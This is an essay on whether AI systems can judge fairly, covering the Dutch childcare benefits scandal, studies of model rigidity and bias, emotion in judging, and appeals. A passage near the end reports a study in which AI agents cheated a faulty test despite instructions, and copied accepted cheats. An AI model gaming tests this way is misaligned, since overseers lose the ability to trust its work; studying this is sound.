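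Officials also rejected a threshold that would have let parents keep the allowance if they had paid, for example, 95 percent of their costs. They said any percentage would be arbitrary and that parents would adjust their behaviour to it. Both objections are correct, but they apply to nearly every numerical rule, including the officials' own, which in effect set the threshold at 100 percent.

Software had only a supporting role. A self-learning model selected suspicious applications, which staff then checked by hand. The model took account of whether the applicant was Dutch, which the country's data protection authority found discriminatory. People chose the all-or-nothing approach, and a human court approved it. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax office appealed and the Council of State overruled those judges.

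In 2004 the Council of State's advisers recommended a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because it thought an office with so many benefits to pay should run like a machine and exceptions would get in the way. Parliament passed the law with only a narrow clause about the assets test.

Lawyers disagree about whether the law left any choice. Under it, a parent "shall owe the entire amount of the recovery". The Venice Commission thinks those words required repayment of the whole allowance, although a court could have softened their effect by applying international law. But the words could also mean that parents must repay all of what they wrongly received, which might be €115. In DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), Bert Marseille, a professor of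 public administration, argues that the law did not oblige the tax office to demand full repayment or the courts to approve it.

In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position, although parliament had not changed the relevant law. It pointed to another provision, which made the allowance depend on the costs of childcare, and concluded that a parent who had paid part of the costs could keep part of the allowance. The judges explained that the many similar cases they had seen over the years had shown them how severe the consequences were.

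Human judges can be as rigid as any machine for years. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a later inquiry found the Council kept approving the approach even after its disastrous consequences were known. Its judges eventually learned from the cases in front of them, which an overseer might never do if it treats each file separately and somebody has fixed its reading of the rule in advance.

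### Law or justice, but not both

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested how AI models handle a conflict between a legal rule and a fair result. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The humans balanced law and justice, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice.

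Giving the models precedents or requiring them to give reasons made little difference. The models became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir asked them to consider sympathy for a party or to predict what a judge would do, but they remained far more rigid than people. In an earlier experiment, Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to judge more like a human, but none worked.

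Some of this strictness may come from obedience rather than an inability to make exceptions. A human judge who promises to follow the law knows that people still expect sensible results, but a model might take the same words literally. However, the research page *AI and the Law* (Bar-Ilan University) describes another experiment in which GPT-4o almost never shared losses with a contract partner in genuine hardship, though people sometimes did. It treated strict enforcement as the right thing to do, not merely as the law. Telling a model to be fair won't make it more lenient if it already treats strict enforcement as fair.

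Developers have since replaced all of these models. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on real criminal cases, using 128 of the 256 it collected from 18 countries. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments: the court's actual decision, a rigid one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and an ungrounded one that argued from the story without proper legal support. A formula compared outcomes and sentence lengths to find which of the three was closest to the model's judgment.

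| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the ungrounded judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

GPT-5.6 agreed with the court most often, in 93.75 percent of cases. Seven of its eight misses were rigid, but eight tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 7 percent of the time. Across the four commercial models, 39 of 53 misses were rigid. That is stronger evidence, although the models all judged the same cases, so a few odd ones may account for several misses. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, mostly made the opposite mistake.

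These results suggest that the best current models are much less rigid than the ones Katz and Zamir tested. But the two tests are quite different, because Katz and Zamir chose cases in which law and justice conflict. A sentencing judge usually has lawful room to consider the circumstances, so a model can be lenient without breaking any rule.

GPT-5.6 also gave the court's exact sentence in 85 percent of cases. That is surprisingly high, given that the federal judges in Partridge and Eldridge's study gave sentences that differed by many years for the same extortionist. The cases were public, so the models may have recognised some of them from training, even though Tu and colleagues changed the names.

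A model's agreement with a court doesn't show that it judges well, because the court may be wrong. Until 2019, a model that agreed with the Dutch Council of State in every childcare benefits case would also have enforced the all-or-nothing rule.

### Writing the exceptions into the rule

A host that wants sensible exceptions could try better instructions, better training or a better rule. Telling the overseer to be fair is risky because, if it responds as Katz and Zamir's models did, it might ignore the 90-day limit altogether. A resident who had been active the day before could then no longer rely on the limit.

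Showing a model what courts have done in similar circumstances might help, but the evidence so far is modest. Tu and colleagues built a system called JusticeAgent around Qwen3.8-27B, without retraining the model. Separate agents establish each fact that the offence requires, and a judging agent then receives notes on how courts have treated comparable circumstances. The system raised the number of cases closest to the court's decision from 70 to 109. Careful fact-finding contributed more than the notes. Removing the notes increased rigid misses only from 12 to 14. The rigid share of all misses fell slightly, from 12 of 19 to 14 of 23, although Tu and colleagues write that errors drift towards the statutory default without the notes.

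A written exception clause may suit a formalist model better than either approach, because the clause is part of the law. The rule could require the overseer to archive anyone inactive for 90 days unless they had a good reason for the inactivity and still want their place. An overseer that applies the law exactly as written then has to consider the reason.

The clause would have to state plainly that it overrides the 90-day limit. Dutch law already had a general principle that the harm from an official decision must not be disproportionate to its purpose. For years the Council of State held that the more specific benefits law prevented this principle from being applied.

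"Good reason" is a standard, so residents would depend on what the overseer considers a good reason. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models' answers with people's on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models mostly tracked human opinion, but their answers varied less and seemed to favour governments and corporations. On a question about immigrant detention, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94 percent of pairings. An overseer with the same tendency might give the company's need for space more weight than a resident's grief.

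Two features would make the standard safer. Kieffaber's idea of asking in advance would work for a standard as well as for a rule, so a resident could find out whether a long meditation counts as a good reason and rely on the answer. The host could also let the overseer use the clause only to spare someone whom the rule covers, never to archive someone whom the rule protects. Favouritism would still be possible, but nobody could use the clause to get rid of a critic who had sent a message last week.

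Suppose the overseer applies this clause to the 250 inactive residents and is wrong about one in ten of them, the same error rate as when it judged without a rule.

| Method | Wrongly archived | Abandoned places left open | Speed for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day rule alone | 50 | 40 | 100% |
| Overseer's judgment alone | 101 | 24 | 100% |
| 90-day rule with the clause | 5 | 60 | 94% |

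The same fallible judgment does far less damage when the overseer can use it only to spare people. Under this limit, 45 people who were ill, grieving or meditating keep running, but there are 20 more abandoned places and everyone runs 6 percent slower.

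## Does a fair judge need emotion?

Letting the overseer spare residents who had a good reason helps only if the overseer can recognize one. Suppose a resident has been inactive for 95 days because their partner died. They write to the overseer, admit they missed the 90-day limit, and ask to stay. Many people would want this letter to move whoever reads it. Others would worry that a reader who spares the author of a moving letter will archive someone who is grieving just as much but writes less well.

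Arguments about emotion in judging often treat four different things as one. A judge can feel sorrow on reading a letter from someone who is grieving. A judge can also recognise the grief without feeling sorrow, as a con artist can. A judge can treat the grief as a reason to decide differently. Finally, a judge can show mercy by imposing a lighter penalty than the rules allow and the person deserves.

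Mercy differs from equity, which corrects a rule where it gives the wrong result. The resident who worked 98 hours because the servers failed has done nothing wrong and needs equity, while a resident who skipped work for parties, regrets it and asks for another chance needs mercy.

A system without feelings can probably still recognise suffering and take it into account. *Outraged AI* (2025) cites research in which language models outperformed humans on some standard tests of emotional intelligence, so they should be able to recognise grief in a letter. Software can also give weight to suffering, as a hospital's triage rules do when they move a patient in severe pain up the queue. Whether it can show mercy depends on whether mercy has to come from compassion. A pardon frees a prisoner even if the president granted it to win votes and felt no compassion.

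### The ideal of the dispassionate judge

An American court wrote in 1897 that tears "have always been considered legitimate arguments before a jury". People expect more restraint from judges. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) notes that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about the parties.

In *The Persistent Cultural Script of Judicial Dispassion* (2011), the law professor Terry Maroney describes a cultural script in which a good judge feels nothing, or at least sets the feeling aside, and calling a judge emotional is a stinging insult. Maroney thinks the script is wrong about human nature, because emotion does not always make people careless, biased or irrational. Anger at a landlord who lied about a gas leak might make a judge read the landlord's other evidence more closely.

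The anger might also make the judge double the damages. Maroney therefore wants judges to regulate their emotions rather than try to eliminate them. A judge who notices the anger can ask whether the facts justify it, then change it or live with it. A judge who believes they have no feelings about a case has no reason to do this. Maroney's later essay, *Judicial Emotion as Vice or Virtue, Perspectives both Ancient and New* (2020), draws on Aristotle, who thought that a good person gets angry at the right people and to the right degree.

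The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives emotion a larger role. Her essay "Equity and Mercy" (1993) connects Aristotle's equity with the Roman philosopher Seneca's account of mercy. Seneca's judge still finds the offender guilty, but considers the whole life that led to the offence and leans towards a lighter penalty. Nussbaum compares this to reading a novel, in which the reader sees a character's choices and obstacles from that character's point of view.

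In *Poetic Justice* (1995), Nussbaum argues that only some emotions should count in a judge's decision. Her model is Adam Smith's "judicious spectator", who cares about the people involved but has no personal stake in the outcome. A judge who fears for their job, or whose brother is the victim, does not meet this condition. Nussbaum also uses novels about people many readers find hard to like, such as Richard Wright's *Native Son*, whose main character kills two women. Her idea is that judges can train themselves to imagine the lives of people unlike them.

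### Who gets the sympathy

The obvious objection is that most judges' sympathy is less well trained than that. It may go to defendants who are attractive, speak well or remind the judge of a relative. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reviews studies in which more attractive defendants received less severe outcomes and judges favoured members of their own ethnic group. In another study it covers, how trustworthy an offender's face looked predicted whether the sentence was death or life in prison. The review concludes that some people were executed simply because of their facial structure. The correlation is disturbing, but it isn't enough to show that.

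Experiments avoid some of this difficulty because researchers can change the person and keep everything else the same. Wistrich and colleagues ran such experiments on judges. According to the law professor Eugene Volokh's summary, the judges' feelings about the parties often materially influenced their rulings, even where the law gave judges no authority to consider those feelings.

Biased sympathy can still be better than none. The 90-day rule caught 50 residents even though they still lived in the hosted world. Suppose 25 of them write well and 25 badly, and a soft-hearted administrator spares 20 of the good writers and 10 of the bad ones. This is unfair because the bad writers are three times as likely to be archived. But an overseer that feels nothing and makes no exceptions would archive all 50, so even the bad writers have a better chance with the administrator.

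That comparison assumes that sparing one resident does not harm another. If the host insists on archiving a fixed number, whenever the administrator spares a resident for a moving letter, somebody else is archived instead, which makes favouritism much harder to excuse. If the host can slow everybody down a little, the administrator can show mercy, even unevenly, without sending another resident to the archive.

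### The war-crimes appeal

Most claims about unfeeling AI judges rest on an experiment first run on human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked US federal judges to decide whether to uphold a lower court's decision in an appeal based on a real case from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

Spamann and Klöhn created four versions of the case by varying whether the defendant seemed sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with an earlier ruling, a fairly weak precedent. The differences between the defendants were legally irrelevant. If judges decide by law, then of these two factors, only the precedent should affect their decisions. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed expected the precedent to matter more.

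The 31 judges did the opposite. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) later compared them with 91 students from elite US law schools, who followed the precedent and did not respond to the defendant in this way. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o nearly the same task, with a statement of facts, the parties' briefs, and summaries of the statute and the lower court's opinion.

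| Who decided | Effect of the precedent | Effect of the defendant's portrayal |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None that the study could detect | Rates of upholding the decision differed by 45 percentage points |
| 91 law students | Strong | No strong effect |
| GPT-4o | Strong | No strong effect |

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. In some prompts they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in others they told it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that they had Claude write and then lightly edited, reports that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

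The result for human judges is less certain than it looks in the table. With only about 15 judges for each defendant, the margin of error on the 45-point gap is roughly 30 points either way. The study could also easily have missed a precedent effect of 20 points. In a preregistered car-accident study, Klerman and Spamann found no evidence of a sympathy effect among 61 judges. Judges may react more strongly to a war criminal than to a motorist, or the first result may have been partly due to chance.

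### Was it a flaw or wisdom?

Jason Willick, a Washington Post columnist quoted by Norton and Rapoport (2025), thought the war-crimes result showed either the fallibility of human judges or their "superior wisdom", and perhaps both. Posner and Saran argue for wisdom. They write, in a passage Norton and Rapoport also quote, that the "apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, and reason that it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

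That last step doesn't follow, because federal judges can be better than students at most of the job and still have picked up a bad habit. Similarly, experienced drivers are safer than learners, but learners may check their mirrors more often.

The design of the experiment also counts against the wisdom explanation. Both defendants faced the same legal question, and their differences had no bearing on it. If upholding the decision would have been unjust to the sympathetic defendant, it would also have been unjust to the unsympathetic one, and a wise judge should have departed from the law for both. Mercy doesn't explain the difference very well either, since Seneca's judge shows mercy when choosing the penalty, after deciding guilt in the ordinary way.

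The judges' written reasons make this worse, because they discussed precedent, other legal points and policy but not the defendant's characteristics. Perhaps the judges did not know what had influenced them, or knew and thought it better not to say. Either way, a prosecutor reading those reasons would have found nothing about the defendant's characteristics to rebut. Maroney describes this problem, in which judges who must appear to have no feelings never have to examine them.

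So the judges' behaviour in this experiment looks more like a flaw. A judge should be able to ignore suffering when it is irrelevant and consider it when it is relevant, and the judges failed to ignore it. GPT-4o did not judge well either, because it failed to consider suffering when it was relevant. It kept dismissing sympathy even after Posner and Saran told it to take sympathy into account.

Some judges keep their sympathy out of the ruling and express it elsewhere. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, told Nancy Rapoport that when the law compels a bad result, "I will hold my nose and do it." Norton might add a footnote saying that she dislikes the outcome, or urge the higher court to reconsider its approach. Her objection does not change the result, but somebody with the power to change the rule finds out that it is causing harm. She also warns lawyers that they may not like the ruling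 and suggests that they settle.

### Newer models do react to emotion

Claude's summary of *Judge AI* suggests that formalism is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture. The experiment could not show that, since it tested only one model and a handful of prompts. Later evidence is mixed. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports Posner as saying that models stayed formalist in further experiments, including the car-accident case, but Katz and Zamir's sympathy prompts had some effect. None of this work repeated the war-crimes appeal on late-2026 models.

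In other tasks, newer models can react to emotion, though not always sensibly. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 leading models play jurors in controversial US criminal cases. Wu kept the facts of each case the same and varied the defendant's background, the juror's political outlook and how emotional the defendant's statement was. Across 432,000 decisions, emotional appeals sometimes backfired, because the simulated jurors could take them as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. Wu notes that human juries do this too.

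*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested whether adding an emotion to a claim changes how reasonable a model rates the claim. Positive emotions raised most models' ratings of unreasonable claims, and anger lowered ratings the most. Remorse had a small effect, which was favourable in some models. GPT-5.1's ratings changed moderately, and Gemini 3 Flash's hardly changed.

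A model therefore doesn't need feelings to have a judge's emotional biases. It can learn from human writing that compassionate people are usually right and angry ones usually wrong, and apply this to a resident who is angry because the host lost their files. An overseer built on one of the more sensitive models might treat residents' pleas as unevenly as the soft-hearted administrator did. However, a model that reacts to anger when playing a juror may not do so when acting as a judge with a statute to apply.

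### What British judges told researchers

*Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025) reports what 12 serving British judges said about AI in three group discussions. Five of the judges sat on the UK Supreme Court, five on the High Court, one on the Court of Appeal and one in a county court. The discussions took place in January 2025, according to the legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg.

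The judges tended to feel that humans can tell when a line of reasoning is leading to an unjust decision. One said that if logic leads to a result that "looks wrong, something's gone badly wrong", and that the judge then has to look for a "practical, humane result". The judges doubted that AI could do this. The remark supports Nussbaum's view up to a point, but a sense that a result looks wrong could come from experience as easily as from compassion, and it could also come from prejudice.

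The judges also spoke of catharsis, the relief people get from telling their story to someone who listens. One thought a trial lets the loser say they had a fair hearing, understand why they lost, and move on. This is a reason for wanting a human judge even if a machine's decision would be equally good. One judge imagined society insisting on humans in cases about taking children from their families, even if AI would decide those cases better and be less swayed by human factors. But the judges knew that attitudes might change after fifteen years of AI making decisions everywhere else.

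Not all of them wanted a human involved in every case. One was content for a "cheap and cheerful" tool to resolve a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but not to send anyone to prison. Another thought human involvement in sentencing minor offences was harmful because it let judges' subjective preferences affect the outcome.

Twelve judges who volunteered cannot represent the whole judiciary, and judges have an obvious interest in believing that their work requires a human. Some of their doubts came from trying tools that invented cases or summarised them wrongly, and newer tools may make these mistakes less often. Their remarks about humane results are more useful as an account of what good judges try to do than as evidence that software cannot do it.

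### Should only the result count?

Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), argues that it should not matter whether a judge has feelings. If a program reliably diagnoses illness, patients should use it, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Likewise, if an AI judge's opinions are as good as those of human judges, society should accept them without asking how the machine produced them.

Volokh proposes a test named after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten average human judges each decide the same ten or so cases. A panel of experts then assesses the opinions without knowing who wrote which, judging mainly how well each one convinces them that its result is right. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human.

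The same test can cover compassion and mercy, because the panel can ask which decisions are wisest and most compassionate as well as legally correct. Volokh accepts that a machine may be incapable of compassion, but says that people need a judge's decisions to be compassionate, not the judge itself. He compares the machine to a program that translates poetry, where it doesn't matter that the program felt nothing if the translation moves the reader.

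Opponents of AI judges argue that the written opinion is only the visible part of a judge's work. A trial judge also has to question a frightened witness, notice that an answer doesn't fit, and decide whether a long silence means guilt or shame. On this view, judges can do that because they have lived a human life, like the people in front of them. Software can compare the silence with thousands of earlier ones, but it has never felt shame. If they are right, even a more powerful model would lack the experience that judging requires.

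These opponents also use the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it. A parrot that has learned to squawk whenever a car breaks the speed limit behaves as the rule requires, but doesn't know the rule exists. A judge is supposed to understand why the rule exists and take responsibility for applying it.

The argument from shared experience is strongest for finding facts, which Volokh says would need a different test. Even there, it is weaker than it seems, because nobody has an independent record of what a witness felt, so it is hard to establish that human judges interpret silences correctly. Wittgenstein's distinction may settle whether a machine is really judging, but that matters less to the grieving resident, who cares more about not being archived.

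Volokh's test has two weaknesses that matter more in practice, and one is that a persuasive opinion can hide a bad decision. Judgments that cited non-existent articles at first fooled even the Polish examiners. The 31 federal judges wrote conventional legal reasons for decisions that followed the defendant's character, and a panel reading any one of those opinions could not have detected this.

Ten cases are also too few to reveal a rare failure. Suppose an overseer handles ordinary pleas well but badly misjudges one resident in 200, such as someone too depressed to defend themselves. A test of ten random cases has only about a 5 percent chance of including such a resident. In a host that holds 200,000 hearings, the overseer would misjudge about 1,000 residents.

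Volokh suggests a better check when he discusses racial bias. Testers can give a program the same case twice, change only the defendant's race and see whether the result changes. The same method would work for charm, eloquence or anger. Nobody can reliably do this to a human judge, who would remember the first case, so machines have an advantage here if someone runs the tests.

In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) asks whether machine-made law could have the legitimacy of human law even if the machine copied human legal reasoning flawlessly. Improving the machine's opinions would not answer this question, because it is about who has the authority to decide.

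### What would the overseer miss in a plea?

Suppose the grieving resident's letter reads: "I know I missed the limit. Other people need the space more than I do. Do whatever you think is right." A literal reader might take this as agreement to archiving. Someone who has lost a partner would be more likely to recognize that the resident has stopped caring what happens to them, and that this is a reason to wait. A good language model could probably detect this too. The danger is that it would detect it, as GPT-4o detected the sympathetic facts, but disregard it because the rule does not mention it.

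The argument from shared experience gives less support to human judges in the hosted world. A human judge has probably grieved, but has never run at half speed, met a copy of themselves or faced thirty years in storage. If some residents are AI persons with no human original, their distress might not resemble human distress at all. A human judge's sympathy would then be a poor guide, and would probably favour the uploaded humans. An AI judge might understand such residents better, but one AI system may not understand another.

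A host could write a duty to consider hardship into its rules. Before archiving anyone, the overseer would have to find out what the resident would lose, including relationships outside the computer, unfinished work and people who depend on them. If the letter left this out, the overseer would have to ask. It would then have to state how much weight it gave each loss and why. Like the clause about good reasons, this duty would be part of the law, so even a formalist overseer would have to apply it.

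This would provide much of what people want from a judge's compassion, though it has not been tested on a case like this one. The duty should depend on the facts of the loss, not on how movingly the resident describes them. The host could check this by giving the overseer pairs of letters with the same facts, one eloquent and one clumsy, and correcting the overseer if its decisions differ. If the host also wants the overseer to show mercy to residents who are at fault, it needs to grant that power separately, because a formalist overseer will not assume it may forgive anyone.

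The duty helps less with hardships that nobody thought to list. A general category for "any other serious loss" would formally cover them, but the overseer would still have to notice that something is a loss. Human judges often notice through feeling, when a result bothers them before they can say why. A host could partly imitate this by having the overseer look for cases where the rule imposes an unusually heavy loss for a trivial breach. It could then follow Norton's practice and report those cases to whoever can change the rule.

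A judge's feelings can also make the judge unwilling to go on. Someone who had to archive 250 residents one after another might lose sleep, complain to the host or refuse to continue. Many would do none of these, and some would get used to the work, as officials have with far worse tasks. But a host has to persuade human judges to keep going, and it would not have to persuade an overseer without feelings, even to archive 200,000 residents.

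## What is lost when no human can hear an appeal?

Even if a host writes exceptions and a duty to consider hardship into its rules, its overseer will still get some cases wrong. Courts expect their own judges to make mistakes too, so the losing side can usually appeal to a higher court. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes the chance to appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard when courts use AI, but the overseer's residents cannot make such an appeal.

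Appeals exist mainly to correct mistakes. A higher court's ruling also settles what the law means in later cases, the loser gets another chance to be heard, and the first judge knows that somebody may examine the decision. Whether a human is needed is a separate question for each of these functions.

### Correcting mistakes

Under the 90-day rule without its exception for good reasons, the overseer archives 250 residents, 50 of whom still lived in the hosted world. If 30 percent of those 50 appeal, a reviewer sees 15 of the mistakes. If the reviewer corrects 80 percent of the mistakes it sees, 12 residents get their places back and 38 stay archived. (A resident who isn't running cannot write an appeal, so somebody would have to file it for them.)

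Most of the 38 never appealed. Even a perfect reviewer of appeals would restore only 15 residents, while a reviewer that automatically checked every case would restore 40, even if it missed a fifth of the mistakes.

Software makes it affordable to review everything, but it may repeat the mistakes it is supposed to catch. If the reviewer is a model similar to the overseer and repeats 70 percent of its errors, automatic review restores only 15 residents. The last row of the table adds a second stage, in which an independent reviewer receives appeals from 30 percent of the residents whom the similar model failed to restore.

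| Type of review | Mistakes reviewed | Residents restored | Still wrongly archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer, appeals only | 15 | 12 | 38 |
| Independent reviewer, every case | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Similar model, every case | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Similar model, then appeals to an independent reviewer | 50 | about 23 | about 27 |

On these invented figures, a poor machine reviewer that checks every case restores slightly more people than a good human reviewer who sees only the few who appeal. The human does better only if more than 37.5 percent of the wrongly archived residents appeal. That rate may be optimistic for this rule, because it applies to people who are ill, grieving or meditating, and someone who could not send one message in 90 days may not manage an appeal either.

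A reviewer can also make new mistakes by restoring people who had really left. But as with the exception for good reasons, these mistakes only slow everyone else down slightly.

All these calculations assume that the reviewer may consider more than whether the rule was applied correctly. Appeal courts often consider only whether the lower court made a legal error. The overseer applied the 90-day limit correctly to all 50 residents, so a reviewer restricted in this way, human or not, would restore none of them.

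### Appeals against platforms

Social media users already appeal many automated decisions. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million moderation decisions directly with the platforms, which reversed about 30 percent of them. Those decisions include removed posts and reduced visibility as well as suspended accounts.

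Appeals Centre Europe is one of the independent bodies that hear disputes between EU users and platforms. It covers six platforms, and its human experts check whether a platform followed its own policies. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the experts saw the disputed content in 2,907 cases in the year to March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of them. For suspended accounts, the closest match to archiving, there were fewer than 150 such cases, and the experts disagreed in 35 percent. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report a disagreement rate of 72.1 percent for disputes that received a substantive legal review at User Rights, a similar body in Berlin where some of them work.

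These percentages show that reviewing a contested decision often changes the result. They are not the platforms' error rates, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

Some of the headline figures are less informative. In Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), more than three-quarters of the centre's first 1,500 or so decisions went against the platform. The comparable share for the following report's period is 88 percent, but 7,378 of those 10,285 decisions were defaults, in which the centre found for the user without seeing the content because the platform had not supplied it. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts, and the centre could properly review fewer than 3 percent of them.

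Winning doesn't guarantee a remedy either, because platforms don't have to follow the decisions. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90 percent of cases, compared with about 13 percent for Meta's platforms. Fewer than 7 percent of people who complained about Meta's platforms eventually got what they wanted.

Users with suspended accounts could appeal to a human, but this did little for most of them because the platform kept both the evidence and the power to restore the account. A host would have the same control over an archived resident. A human appeal judge who could not inspect the host's logs or order a restart would be less useful to the resident than an AI reviewer who could do both.

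### Why AI reviewers may fail together

A second opinion helps only if the second reviewer makes different mistakes. Language models learn from much the same text, so a misreading common in published judgments can end up in all of them. Their developers also train them in similar ways, which can lead them to miss the same things. If the host uses one model for every case and it misjudges one grieving resident, it will probably misjudge all the others in the same way.

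Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers, so a host that buys its overseer and reviewer from competing developers may gain less independence than it hoped.

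The 70 percent in the table is the chance that the reviewer gets a case wrong when the overseer has already got it wrong. The 60 percent figure is not an estimate of that chance, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Nobody has measured that chance for anything like an archiving decision.

Researchers call widespread reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that employers who all adopt the same algorithm can end up with worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgment. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person?*, examined the risk that the same applicants get rejected everywhere. A resident who moved to a new host could face this risk if both hosts ran the same overseer.

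Using several models does not guarantee that one of them is unbiased. *LLMs on Trial* (2026) audited 16 models with 177,100 case descriptions, varying details about the people involved, and found widespread systematic judicial bias.

Human appeal judges can also make the same mistakes as each other, because they attend similar law schools and read the same precedents. The Dutch Council of State, for example, upheld the all-or-nothing approach to childcare benefits for years. But some lower-court judges had disagreed, so the Council at least had an opposing view to consider, which a set of identical models might never produce.

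AI systems can also pick up bad practices from one another after training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents running on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and the instructions forbade cheating to pass it. In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

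Vaid also added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent.

These results apply only partly to judging. Every task was a programming problem in which the agents had to pass a test that honest work could not pass, and a judge normally has no such test. But courts keep a record of accepted decisions, which later judges are supposed to follow. If a reviewer upheld a decision in which the overseer had invented a fact to fill a gap, as the software in the Polish exam did, later judges might invent facts too. Vaid's experiments make that plausible but don't demonstrate it.

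The results also depended heavily on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. With another model, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate fell from 70 to 39 percent. A host could therefore give each appeal to a fresh copy of the model that has not read the overseer's reasoning. This would reduce copying but would not remove mistakes that both copies learned in training.

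### Developing the law

A higher court also has to decide questions that earlier cases leave open. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, after whom the drafting tool in Los Angeles is named, had to decide when a barge owner must keep a crewman on board. Under his formula, an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. If a crewman costs $50 and prevents a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000, the expected loss is $100 and the owner should have paid for the crewman.

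Kralik, a retired Los Angeles judge, uses this case in *Keep humans on the bench* (2026) to argue that the law needs ideas that existing rulings don't contain. He accepts that an AI system may soon be as inventive as humans, but asks what political motives would guide it.

Kralik also sees value in disagreement among trial judges. Each may view a new situation differently, and appeal courts can then choose among several worked-out answers. Appeal courts lose that choice if every trial judge relies on one program.

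This is an argument for keeping some of the inconsistency between judges that makes human courts look so bad. It harms people who happen to get the wrong judge, but it helps later litigants by producing a better rule. A host could probably get the same benefit more fairly by having several models write opposing opinions before anyone decides the case. How well this works depends on whether the models really disagree.

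Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, warns that courts may come to depend on technology that locks existing law in place. The Dutch childcare benefits cases show how this could happen. A model trained on the Council of State's rulings from before October 2019 would have applied the harsh interpretation of the benefits law, and a similar model hearing the appeal would have upheld it.

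A capable model could learn from a series of sad cases, as the Council's judges eventually did, if somebody let it compare them. The greater difficulty is authority, because choosing a new rule for everybody is close to legislating, and being clever does not give a model the right to legislate for the residents. The overseer could instead collect the open questions that appeals raise and pass them to whoever makes the rules. The rule-makers need not be biological humans, and could be the residents themselves.

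### Being heard

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought adjudication was special because the person affected can present evidence and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, adds that a hearing respects people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. Opponents of AI judges doubt that software can provide this. A feature in The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges compute without deliberating and cannot reproduce the feeling that someone has listened.

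In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested whether ordinary Americans agree. Participants read about a man who lost his case before either a human or an algorithm. In the first study, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The second study used only the bail case. In some versions he had a hearing, and in some he could easily follow the reasoning behind the decision. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

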